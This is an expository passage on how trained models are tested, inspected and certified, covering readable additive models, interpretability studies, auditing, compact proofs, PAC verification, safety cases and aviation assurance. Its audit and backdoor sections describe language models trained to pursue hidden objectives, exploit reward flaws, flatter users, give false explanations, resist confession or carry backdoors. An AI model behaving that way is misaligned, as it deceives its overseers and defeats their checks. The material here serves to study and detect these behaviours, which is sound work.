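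The researchers knew ways to correct the neural network for asthma, but they rejected it because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received intensive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy was a sign of low risk. They chose logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma but let them change the weight by hand. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on 14,199 of the patients and found the asthma effect again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, which the original project had not noticed.

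A held-out test would not have revealed any of this. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so asthma predicted survival for them too. Flattening the asthma curve would probably have made the model's predictions on them slightly worse. A bound computed from these patients would have held only for patients who get the usual care, but the hospital needed to know about patients it would send home. More data of the same kind would not have helped, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect better data is usually unethical.

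Caruana (2022) pointed out in a talk that the original model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under normal treatment. It needs repair before doctors use it to choose the treatment. The model's error rate on a test is the same for both users, so the inspector has to know what the model is for.

The malware company could make a similar mistake. Suppose one of its 100 features is a file's creation date, and its malicious files came from an old archive while its harmless files came from new computers. The date curve would then add a large score to every old file. The held-out files have the same flaw, so the error rate on them would still be 2%. An analyst who saw the curve would probably object at once, since a hospital has many harmless old files and worries most about new malware. If the company flattened the curve, held-out errors might rise from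 200 to 300 and the limit on true error from 2.25% to 3.3%, but the classifier would probably do better at the hospital.

Unlike testing, reading a model gives no error rate and works only where the inspector has some expectation of what the model should look like. Someone who approves all 100 curves still can't tell whether the classifier errs on 1% of files or 5%. Anyone might question the asthma rule, but real malware classifiers also use features such as how often each byte value occurs in a file, and nobody knows what those curves should look like.

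Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining the model may change the curves for other features. If the company deleted the date and retrained, a related feature, such as the version of the software that built the file, might pick up the date's effect. Flattening the date's curve in the finished model is safer, but a related curve may already carry part of the effect.

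Size also makes a model hard to inspect, as Muehlhauser suspected. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They examined only the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients. This explains individual predictions well, but it could easily miss a bad term that matters only for rare kinds of patients.

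### What readability costs in accuracy

On the two hospital tasks, the readable models did about as well as the opaque ones. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest (many trees, equal votes) | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| One curve per feature | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
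| Curves plus pairs of features | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, where she says simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. She adds that a readable model helps people improve the data. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, while reading the results and reprocessing the data led to significant gains.

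Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial product that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It requires more than 130 inputs. According to Rudin, a model with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, is equally accurate. She had not yet encountered a high-stakes problem that required an opaque model, and suggested that companies prefer opaque models partly because it is hard to charge for a model with three rules.

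*Transparent AI by Design* (Demirović, 2025) gives a more recent example from cancer research. Other researchers had trained a boosted ensemble to predict which mutations are dangerous, and had found ordinary decision trees unsatisfactory. Demirović used an algorithm that searches all small trees for the best one. It found a tree with only three questions that matched the ensemble. Both scored about 93% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms.

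These individual cases come from researchers who favour readable models, and broader comparisons are less encouraging. *TabArena* (2025) ranks methods across 51 data sets by Elo, the rating system used in chess. *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains that a method rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of data sets. After tuning, the explainable boosting machine scored 1,292, compared with 1,446 for XGBoost and 1,532 for LightGBM, another form of gradient boosting. At those ratings, LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine on about 80% of data sets.

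The losses were usually small, however. On average, the best method on each data set had 14.4% less error than the explainable boosting machine and 8.3% less than LightGBM. These figures suggest the readable model had roughly 7% more error than LightGBM. If LightGBM misclassified 2% of the company's files, a readable model might misclassify about 2.1%. This is a rough guide, because TabArena uses AUC, not the misclassification rate, for problems with two labels.

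The gap with the best opaque models has probably grown since then. In November 2026, *TabAbax* listed 99 methods on TabArena, and the leaders were large pretrained networks similar to TabPFN. But *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that explainable boosting machines did better on average than XGBoost on another collection, where the task is to predict numbers, not labels.

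Rudin is right that a readable model need not be less accurate, but a buyer who knows nothing else about a problem should expect a small loss of accuracy. The company can easily check this on its own files by training both kinds of model. A method gets full credit on TabArena for patterns like the asthma rule because, as *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) notes, the data sets are i.i.d.

### Explaining an opaque model afterwards

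Rudin argues that when separate software explains an opaque model's answers, the explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it always matched the model, a company could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which ones. For a malware filter, those cases might be the files that attackers exploit.

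An explanation can also match a model's predictions without calculating them the same way. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could have matched COMPAS's predictions even if COMPAS never used race. A curve in an additive model doesn't have this problem, because the model uses that curve to calculate its predictions.

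### How well people inspect

Reading a model helps only if the reader notices what is wrong with it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model worked and others saw only its predictions, which were the same for both groups.

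In its simplest form, the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. This formula works for ordinary apartments. But the researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million, to test whether people who could see the formula would be better at recognising that this price was too high.

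In the first experiment, people who could see the model did worse than people who couldn't, staying closer to its inflated price. If seeing the model made no difference, a gap that large would occur only about 0.3% of the time. People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have made their estimates more accurate.

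| Experiment | People | Change from the first experiment | Effect of seeing the model on correcting its error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,250 | none | harmful |
| 2 | 750 | prices cut to a tenth | harmful |
| 3 | 1,000 | people made their own estimates first | no clear effect |
| 4 | 800 | half saw a warning about unusual apartments | harmful without the warning, no clear effect with it |

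Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. The results of the third and fourth experiments fit this explanation and suggest remedies. A hospital's analyst could judge a file before seeing the classifier's reasons, and software could flag unusual files.

The participants were members of the public who judged one case at a time, not auditors checking a model before anyone used it. The researchers came closer to an audit when they read the formula, noticed that it overvalued bathrooms, and used that to design the apartment with three bathrooms. They say this would have been harder with an opaque model.

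In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) altered census data to include common problems, then gave 11 professional data scientists a model trained on it. Six had an additive model with its curves, and five had boosted trees with SHAP, a tool that divides the credit for each prediction among the features. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems.

One fault was easy to see on a plot. The researchers had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, so predicted income jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 people questioned the jump. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

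In a follow-up survey of 197 people, those who used the additive model read their plots more accurately than those who used SHAP. For some participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names on the plots so that the least important features appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicions, and on average they still considered it ready for use.

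Experience in data science may not be enough to prevent mistakes in reading a model's explanations. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, asked 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists ten questions about a model and its SHAP plots. The novices got 80.9% right and the experts 74.2%, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. The novices studied the plots more thoroughly but tended to rely on them too much, while the experts were more critical but only skimmed them.

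Experiments with planted faults can measure how often inspectors notice them. Four of the 11 data scientists noticed the jump at 38. If the 11 were a random sample of their profession, the best estimate would be that 36% of data scientists would notice it, and we could be 95% confident that at least 13% would. If five inspectors each had an independent 36% chance of noticing the jump, at least one would notice it about 90% of the time. But inspectors with similar training probably overlook similar things, much as separately written programs fail on the same inputs, so the true figure is likely to be lower.

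## Inspecting a neural network

If the company replaced its vote of stumps with a neural network of a million weights, its analyst would have no curves to read. A large language model has billions of weights, and a single weight usually means nothing by itself. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm the weights implement, then test their account by experiment.

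### Features, circuits and interventions

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for something a person can name, for example "this file encrypts other files". Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. They label each pattern by looking at the inputs where it is strongest. A circuit is a part of the network that computes one thing from another, such as the weights that turn the encryption feature into a verdict of "malicious".

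Researchers intervene on the network because a feature's label can be wrong, and a feature can be present without affecting the answer. They might set the encryption feature to zero, which is called ablation, and run the remaining layers as usual. If this changes the ransomware verdict, and removing other patterns of the same size doesn't, the network was probably using that feature.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer had one layer with one attention head, which gives each input number a share of attention and combines the inputs in those proportions.

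The weights suggested a simple algorithm. One circuit gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, so the largest gets the most attention. Another circuit copies that number to the output. The order of the four numbers did not seem to matter. To test this, the researchers zeroed the part of the attention circuit that depends on position, and average accuracy barely changed, going from 99.92% to 99.93%.

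### The case for inspecting before deployment

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that developers should use this kind of understanding to decide whether to deploy a system. He assumed that training alone would not guarantee good behaviour in use. Nobody can simulate every situation the chief executive of Amazon might face, and people will look for ways to exploit any system they encounter. Some inputs can't appear in a test. Filan's example was the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. A system that behaved well until it saw those factors would have passed every test developers could run at the time.

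If a failure would be catastrophic, developers need to identify the risk before the failure happens. Filan therefore wanted criteria that they could check before running the system, such as whether it contains anything that works like a goal. He also wanted a trusted algorithm to do the inspecting, because an unverified learned system would itself need to be inspected.

Filan conceded that nobody knew whether anyone could extract the relevant facts from a typical network in a feasible amount of time. In the discussion that followed, a critic doubted that anyone understands, down to the logic gates, how a laptop loads a website, even though people design laptops to be understandable. The critic said that human labour already made up more than 99% of the cost of an image classifier understood in this way, and that even if that labour grew only in proportion to a network's size, an understood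 system might cost 100 times as much as an opaque one. Filan replied that only the developers have to understand the system, and that few people had seriously tried.

Developers could instead begin with weak systems and fix problems as they appear. Filan answered that someone is always the first to use a system of a given power, and its problems may be unlike those of weaker systems. This is a good reason to want inspection, but it doesn't make inspection easier. Nobody has fully explained how a large model works, so researchers have measured whether partial inspection finds faults that tests miss.

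### Blind audits

In 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and gave four teams about three days to discover it. The objective was to exploit known flaws in the program that scores answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that such recipes score well. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective, the fastest in about 90 minutes. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

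This is encouraging but weak evidence for inspection. Even if access made no difference, there was a one-in-four chance that the one team to fail would be the team with the least access. The training data also included documents describing the flaws, so the winners could benefit from searching the data as well as studying the network. In another exercise, which Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran the same year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that deliberately did badly on tests.

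### Auditing benchmarks

People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent instead in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

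| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Uses the model's internals? | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | no | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | no | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts for imagined user messages | no | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings forced on its answers | no | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make it more "honest" | yes | 22.3% |

The "honest" model often reported faults it didn't have, so the agent followed false leads. Tools that use a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for the models that were easiest to audit. For the models with the strongest training against confession, these tools lowered success by almost four points.

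Sometimes a tool revealed good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model cheated on programming tasks by writing code that only worked for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. With another model, which was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the same tool raised the agent's success from 1 of 16 runs to 8, while varied text completions raised it to 15.

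Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour. If an audit finds 58% of such behaviours and never flags a clean model, a clean result lowers that chance to about 4.5%. On the hardest group of models, average success across tools was 22.2%, and at that rate a clean result would lower the chance only to 8%. The real value of an audit may be smaller still, because every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the results don't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a clean one.

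Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested whether tools that read a model's internals add anything to what can be learned from its written output. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, such as whether to buy a car given its colour, horsepower and other features. Each model followed a hidden decision tree that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their decisions truthfully, a third to give a false explanation, and a third to give none. An AI investigator saw ten decisions, along with the output of at most one tool, and had to work out the rule. The table gives the share of new decisions that the investigator's rule predicted correctly.

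| Information besides ten decisions | True explanations | No explanations | False explanations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

Relevance patching passes credit for the answer backwards through the network to find how much each fact contributed. It was the only one of these internal tools that clearly helped. Zhong and colleagues found that its scores depended mostly on whether a fact affected the decision, whereas several other tools' scores depended more on which fact it was. An AI research agent then tried 78 variations over about 25 hours and improved on relevance patching by only one or two points.

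Even the gain from relevance patching looks modest beside the result of a simple program that had no access to the network. The program used the fact that the rule was a decision tree, and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, so knowing what kind of rule to look for helped almost as much as seeing inside the model.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) gives another reason for caution about audits that find something. Across its models with planted biases, an auditing agent's success without internal tools had a correlation of 0.79 with how often the model stated its bias. Such audits are least able to catch models that never mention their bias, which are the models a buyer should worry about most.

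These experiments use narrow, planted behaviours, and more capable investigators may learn more from the same tools. But on current evidence, a buyer who commissions an audit should pay for varied questioning of the model first and treat inspection of the network as a supplement.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An audit gives a buyer a list of suspected problems. Gross and colleagues used their explanation of how a network does the largest-number task to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. They trained 151 networks on the task and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, which differ in how much of the explanation they use.

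The longest proof uses no knowledge of the network's internal structure and tries all 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. A shorter one uses the network's division into circuits. If a network is right on certain simple sequences, which contain at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the sequences that mix them. The number of cases to check then grows with the cube of the number of values each position can take, instead of the fourth power.

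The shortest proofs avoid even this list. They rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and replace parts of the network with simple approximations. Each proof must then allow for the worst possible effect of whatever the approximations leave out.

| Proof | Average accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
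| Use the division into circuits | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Use the fuller explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without one refinement | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The refinement in the third row doubles the limit with about the same work by using the fact that part of the network's calculation barely changes with one of its inputs. The limits were also tighter for networks whose attention circuits matched the explanation more closely. A better explanation can therefore give either a shorter proof or a better guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using such proofs to grade explanations that researchers found by other methods.

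A buyer would still get a better bound on accuracy from a test. If a network made eight errors on 10,000 random sequences, the buyer could be 95% confident that its accuracy was at least 99.86%. The proof's bound of 95.3% is lower, but it can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample.

Leftover errors make the method hard to extend. Suppose ten parts of a network each differ from the explanation by up to 1 unit, in directions that nobody understands. The proof has to allow for a total error of 10, though unrelated errors would typically add up to about 3. With many layers, the allowance can be much larger than the answer. In one of the short proofs, approximating three sets of weights separately gave an error limit orders of magnitude above the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

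The task also has an exact definition of the right answer. No such definition exists for "malicious", so the company could not prove in this way that its network classifies files correctly. It could only prove a property it can define, such as that the network agrees with the vote of stumps on a stated share of possible inputs.

Later papers by Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied compact proofs to other small networks. Gross and colleagues suggested estimating what typically happens instead of assuming the worst case.

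### Estimates without proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, is developing such estimates, called heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument uses a network's weights to estimate its behavior, treating its parts as unrelated unless somebody has found a relation. For the ten leftover errors, the estimated total would be about 3. The estimate can be wrong, because nobody has proved that the errors are unrelated.

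The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also dropped the requirement that a person understand the explanation. Its paper *Competing with sampling* allows an explanation to be as large and incomprehensible as the network, as long as an algorithm can use it to estimate the network's behaviour.

If the input to a single unit follows a standard normal distribution, and the unit passes on positive inputs and turns negative ones into zero, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate of this average from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006, while the formula gives the answer without running any inputs.

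*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to whole networks. The method starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates, layer by layer, the averages, variances and correlations of the activations, and how far the activations depart from a bell curve. The average at the last layer is the estimate of the network's average output. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the squared error was in some cases more than 100 times lower than that of sampling with the same amount of computation.

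The advantage was largest for rare events. The method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random trials. That many trials would have only a 1% chance of producing one such event. Testing alone would need millions of trials without a failure to rule out failures this rare, so a similar method for real systems would be very valuable.

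But these networks had random weights and had learned nothing. The theory limits only the average error over random networks, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one. On networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling. *Low probability estimation* reports that an earlier ARC project's methods for estimating the probability of rare language model outputs also beat simple sampling, but the team then moved to simpler networks to develop the theory.

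*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a plan to watch a model's training and record each new piece of structure in the weights. An algorithm would use this record to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model until the estimate was low enough. The author, an ARC researcher, admits that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using structure in this way. ARC's executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet" in *Returning to ARC*.

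*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises another difficulty. An algorithm that looks for the explanation that best accounts for a model's good performance could miss any scheming against its developers, because the scheming contributes nothing to that performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that the answers to most such questions had become much clearer, though perhaps no more comforting.

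### Checking an untrusted trainer's work

The company might pay an outside firm to train its classifier. A held-out test would put a bound on the classifier's error but would not show whether the firm trained it well. If the classifier errs on 8% of files, perhaps no rule of that kind can do much better, or perhaps the firm stopped training early to save money.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff asked in 2021 whether the firm could prove that its result is close to the best possible, without the company having to repeat the training. Their paper is a chapter of *Topics in the Theory of Learning* (Shafer, 2023). In their setting, called PAC verification, a verifier with limited data exchanges messages with a prover that has more data or better access to it. The verifier then either accepts a classifier or rejects the prover's claim. The protocol must meet two conditions with high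 probability.

- **Completeness:** if the prover is honest, the verifier accepts a classifier whose true error is within e of the best in a stated set of rules.
- **Soundness:** whatever a dishonest prover does, the verifier does not accept a classifier worse than that.

A simplified case shows why checking can be easier than learning. Suppose the classifier may look only at a file's size, and must call every file at or above some threshold malicious. The firm proposes a threshold of 0.50 and reports that it errs on 8% of files, because malicious files below 0.50 make up 4% of all files and harmless files at or above 0.50 make up another 4%. Any higher threshold would miss the same malicious files, and any lower one would raise false alarms on the same harmless files. Every threshold therefore errs on at least 4% of files, so the firm's choice has at most twice the lowest possible error.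 The company can confirm this by estimating the two frequencies from its own labelled files, without searching for a threshold itself.

Shafer shows that the saving in data can be quadratic but never larger. For a set of rules built from 10,000 separate thresholds, learning takes about 10,000 examples, while checking can take closer to 100, ignoring constants and the required accuracy. Checking can take fewer because testing whether data match a stated list of frequencies requires fewer examples than estimating the whole list. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) proves that PAC verification and a form of such testing are roughly equivalent. For some other sets of rules, checking saves little or nothing.

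The prover may also have a better kind of access. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) distinguishes protocols in which the verifier only uses fewer examples from those in which only the prover can ask for the label of any input it chooses. Shafer gives a protocol of the second kind for rules made of a few parity patterns, each of which depends on whether an even or odd number of certain bits are 1. Researchers believe nobody can learn these rules efficiently from random examples, but a verifier that sees only random examples can efficiently check a prover's answer.

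A hospital that only needs an error rate below 3% has no use for such a protocol, because it can estimate the error rate directly on held-out data. The protocols are more useful to the company, which wants to know whether it got what it paid for. But they check average error, so a dishonest firm could satisfy them and still tamper with the classifier's answers on a few files.

### Backdoors and learnability

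A backdoor is a change to a model that makes it behave differently on a particular input, called the trigger. Someone at the outside firm could make the classifier label one piece of ransomware harmless. If the change affects one file in a million, a test on 10,000 random files has only a 1% chance of including an affected one.

In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) define a game to study whether a defender can recognise a backdoor's trigger when it arrives.

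1. The attacker chooses a source of files and an honest classifier from a stated set.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier from the same set. It must give a different answer on the trigger but may disagree with the honest one on at most a share ε of files.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either the honest classifier with an ordinary random file, or the backdoored classifier with the trigger. The defender can read the classifier and run it on other random files, and has to decide which case this is.

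The choice in step 2 must be random. If the attacker could pick the trigger first, the honest and backdoored classifiers could swap roles, and no defender could tell which was the original.

The lowest failure rate that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is proportional to dε, up to the 50% that comes from guessing, where d is the VC dimension of the set of classifiers. The amount of data needed for learning also depends on d. The defender labels a batch of random files with the suspect classifier and trains a new classifier on them. The batch is small enough that it probably contains no file on which the backdoor changes the classifier's output. The defender then checks whether the two classifiers agree on the file in question, repeats this with many batches, and takes a majority vote.

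A vote of 1,000 stumps has a VC dimension of roughly 10,000, if we ignore logarithms. If ε is one in a million, the proof uses batches of about 200,000 files and bounds the failure rate at about 15%. If ε is one in 100 million, the bound falls to about 0.15%, but the proof needs more than a thousand batches of 20 million files each. The suspect classifier supplies the labels, so nobody needs to label the files by hand.

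The general method also takes exponential time. If an efficient learner exists for the set of classifiers, the defender can use it instead, so efficient learnability implies efficient defence. Christiano and colleagues show that the converse is false by constructing a set of random functions that is easy to defend but that nobody can learn efficiently. Any two of these functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no suitable backdoored function to choose. Cryptographic results nevertheless show that no efficient inspection can detect some planted behaviours.

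Decision trees have a much faster defence. Suppose that inputs are strings of bits, all equally likely, and that the tree has 1,000 end points and tests one bit at each step. An input reaches a given end point after d tests with probability 2⁻ᵈ, so at most 0.1% of inputs need 20 tests or more. Suppose the honest tree tests j bits of the trigger and the backdoored tree tests k. The two trees disagree on every input that matches the trigger on all of those bits, and such inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ʲ⁺ᵏ⁾ of the total. If the trees may disagree on only one input in a trillion, j + k must be at least 40. The honest tree almost certainly needs fewer than 20 tests, so the backdoored tree must need more than 20. The defender can therefore flag any input that needs 20 or more tests, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

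Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training and stops when it no longer sees signs of training. Their theorem does not cover that behaviour, because it assumes an attacker who must make the backdoor work for a random trigger, and here there is no such attacker. They also distrust retraining as a defence in this case, since a similar learning process would have produced the behaviour.

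They see more promise in defences like the one for trees, which examine how a model reaches its answer on a given input. But they have few examples, and an obvious extension to logical formulas, flagging inputs that produce unusual combinations of values at the gates, fails. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least one time in eight on random inputs, so the trigger produces nothing unusual at any single gate.

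## Deciding whether the evidence is enough to rely on the system

A held-out test, a robustness certificate and a set of curves each provide different information about the company's classifier, but none of them is an estimate of how often the hospital will come to harm. Engineers in rail, nuclear power and other dangerous industries connect evidence to the risk of harm by writing a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a learned model takes four steps.

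1. Name the hazard and the highest rate at which it is tolerable.
2. Trace the path from a model error to the hazard, and estimate how often each step along it happens.
3. Calculate the hazard rate, using the proved limit on the model's error, and compare it with the tolerable rate.
4. List the assumptions behind these figures, who checks each one, and what happens if it is false.

In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) proposed carrying error bounds into hazard analysis in this way. They point out that this requires more of learned software than standards require of ordinary software. The car industry's ISO 26262, for example, assumes that enough rigour in development makes the remaining risk acceptable, and doesn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a software failure.

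### From missed files to a hospital shutdown

Kaindl and Kramer give no numerical example, so the figures below are invented, except for the limit on missed malware, which comes from the held-out test. Suppose the hazard is that malware shuts down the hospital's clinical systems, and that the hospital can tolerate this once in 50 years.

| Step | Rate |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious files that reach the hospital | 200 a year |
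| Share that the classifier misses, at most | 3.4% |
| Share of missed files that someone opens | 20% |
| Share of opened files that spread and cause a shutdown | 5% |
| Shutdowns | 0.068 a year, or one in about 15 years |

This rate is too high. To meet the target, the classifier could miss at most 1% of malicious files, but it missed 3% in the test, so more testing wouldn't help. The hospital could keep the same classifier and divide its network so that only 1% of opened files cause a shutdown, which would reduce the rate to one shutdown in about 74 years.

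The multiplication is valid only if the last share is the share among files that the classifier missed. That share may be higher than the share among all malware, because malware that evades one defence may be better than average at evading others. If the missed files are three times as likely to spread, the hospital should expect a shutdown about every 25 years, and the case fails. If each of the three shares has a separate 95% limit, the hospital can be only 85% confident that all three limits hold.

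Kaindl and Kramer suggest collecting more data and retraining whenever the bound is too high. The company would then need fresh test files each time or a correction for the number of attempts. They also want the new data to include difficult cases, but acknowledge that hand-picking these may break the assumption that training and test data come from the same source.

### Who checks the assumptions

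A safety case is more useful if the hospital decides in advance what it will do when an assumption fails.

| Assumption | Who checks it, and how | What happens if it is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The test files resemble the hospital's files | Hospital analysts label a sample of their own files | The hospital drops the 3.4% limit and uses its own |
| The labels are right | An outside laboratory relabels a random sample | The company raises the limit to allow for wrong labels |
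| Nobody used the test files to design the classifier | An auditor holds the files and logs each use | The company tests again on new files |
| About 200 malicious files arrive a year | The security team reviews its mail logs | The team recalculates the hazard rate |
| Missed files spread no more easily than others | Hired testers run missed files on a copy of the network | The team uses the rate they measure |
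| The files have not changed since the test | The security team labels new files every month | The hospital holds back attachments until a new test |

The last check can reveal a rise in false alarms, but it can't reliably reveal a rise in misses. If only one file in a thousand is malicious, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no malware. To notice a rise in misses, the team needs another source, such as files that other defences stopped.

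### A monitor that refuses unfamiliar inputs

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) show in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that a classifier's true error is the same quantity as the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, if inputs occur as often as they will in real use. A learning-theory bound on true error can therefore be compared directly with the standard's targets for that probability.

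Some researchers doubt that a neural network can be safe enough alone, because failures are too easy to find. They therefore add a monitor that checks every input.

1. Record the network's internal activations on known examples, and group similar ones.
2. Draw a box around each group, and mark it good or bad according to whether the network was right about those examples.
3. Accept the network's answer to a new input if its activations fall in a good box, and reject it if they fall in a bad one.
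4. Use the examples in each box to bound the error there, and estimate how often new inputs will fall in the boxes.

Suppose the company's monitor has 100 good boxes and the company wants 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1% in every one. If the monitor makes no errors in testing, the company needs about 760 files per box, or 76,000 in all, compared with 300 to show that the average error rate across the boxes is at most 1%. The files should be new, because the company drew the boxes around the old ones.

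In return, the limit still holds under some changes in the mix of files. If the error rate in every box is below 1%, the rate across all accepted files is also below 1%, however the files are divided among the boxes. But the files inside each box must still resemble the tested ones, and an attacker can still search a box for the remaining errors. Bensalem and colleagues leave a guarantee for the network and monitor together to future work.

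### Learning assurance in aviation

Aviation regulators have gone further than most in writing generalization guarantees into guidance. Makers of ordinary flight software trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but they can't do this for a million trained weights. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed "learning assurance", which shifts scrutiny to the data and the training process. In a paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency said the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on sampled data will generalize adequately to data from real operations.

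*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the W-shaped process that EASA developed with Daedalean, a Swiss company that builds flight-control software, in two projects between 2019 and 2021. One project studied a neural network that guides landings by camera, and the other a network that spots nearby aircraft. Ordinary development follows a V, from requirements down to code and back up through verification. The W adds a second dip for learning, in which engineers prepare the data, train the model and test it. They then convert the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because the conversion could invalidate a guarantee established on other computers.

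The agency's concept paper of March 2024 turns this into numbered objectives. Three of them concern generalization.

- **LM-04:** "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds."
- **LM-09:** the applicant should measure the trained model's performance on the test data. The accompanying guidance sends the result to the safety assessment.
- **LM-14:** the applicant should verify the bounds from LM-04 using the test data.

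As an example of a bound, EASA gives a formula based on the VC dimension d, in which the gap between training error and true error is below

√((d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n).

The company's vote of 1,000 stumps has a VC dimension of roughly 10,000. With 10,000 training files and 95% confidence, the formula allows a gap of up to 83 percentage points. With a million files it allows 23 points, and the company would need about 1.2 billion files to reduce that to one point. The concept paper notes that such bounds are often too large for big models unless the amount of training data is unreasonable. For now, it allows bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity but require a large separate test set. The company's 2.25% limit is a bound of this kind.

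LM-14 adds little when the bound is loose, because almost any test result is consistent with a bound that allows a gap of 83 points. In that case, assurance comes mainly from the requirement for independent test data. The concept paper warns that engineers may need a new test set if they change the data or the training after a disappointing test.

### What the follow-up research found

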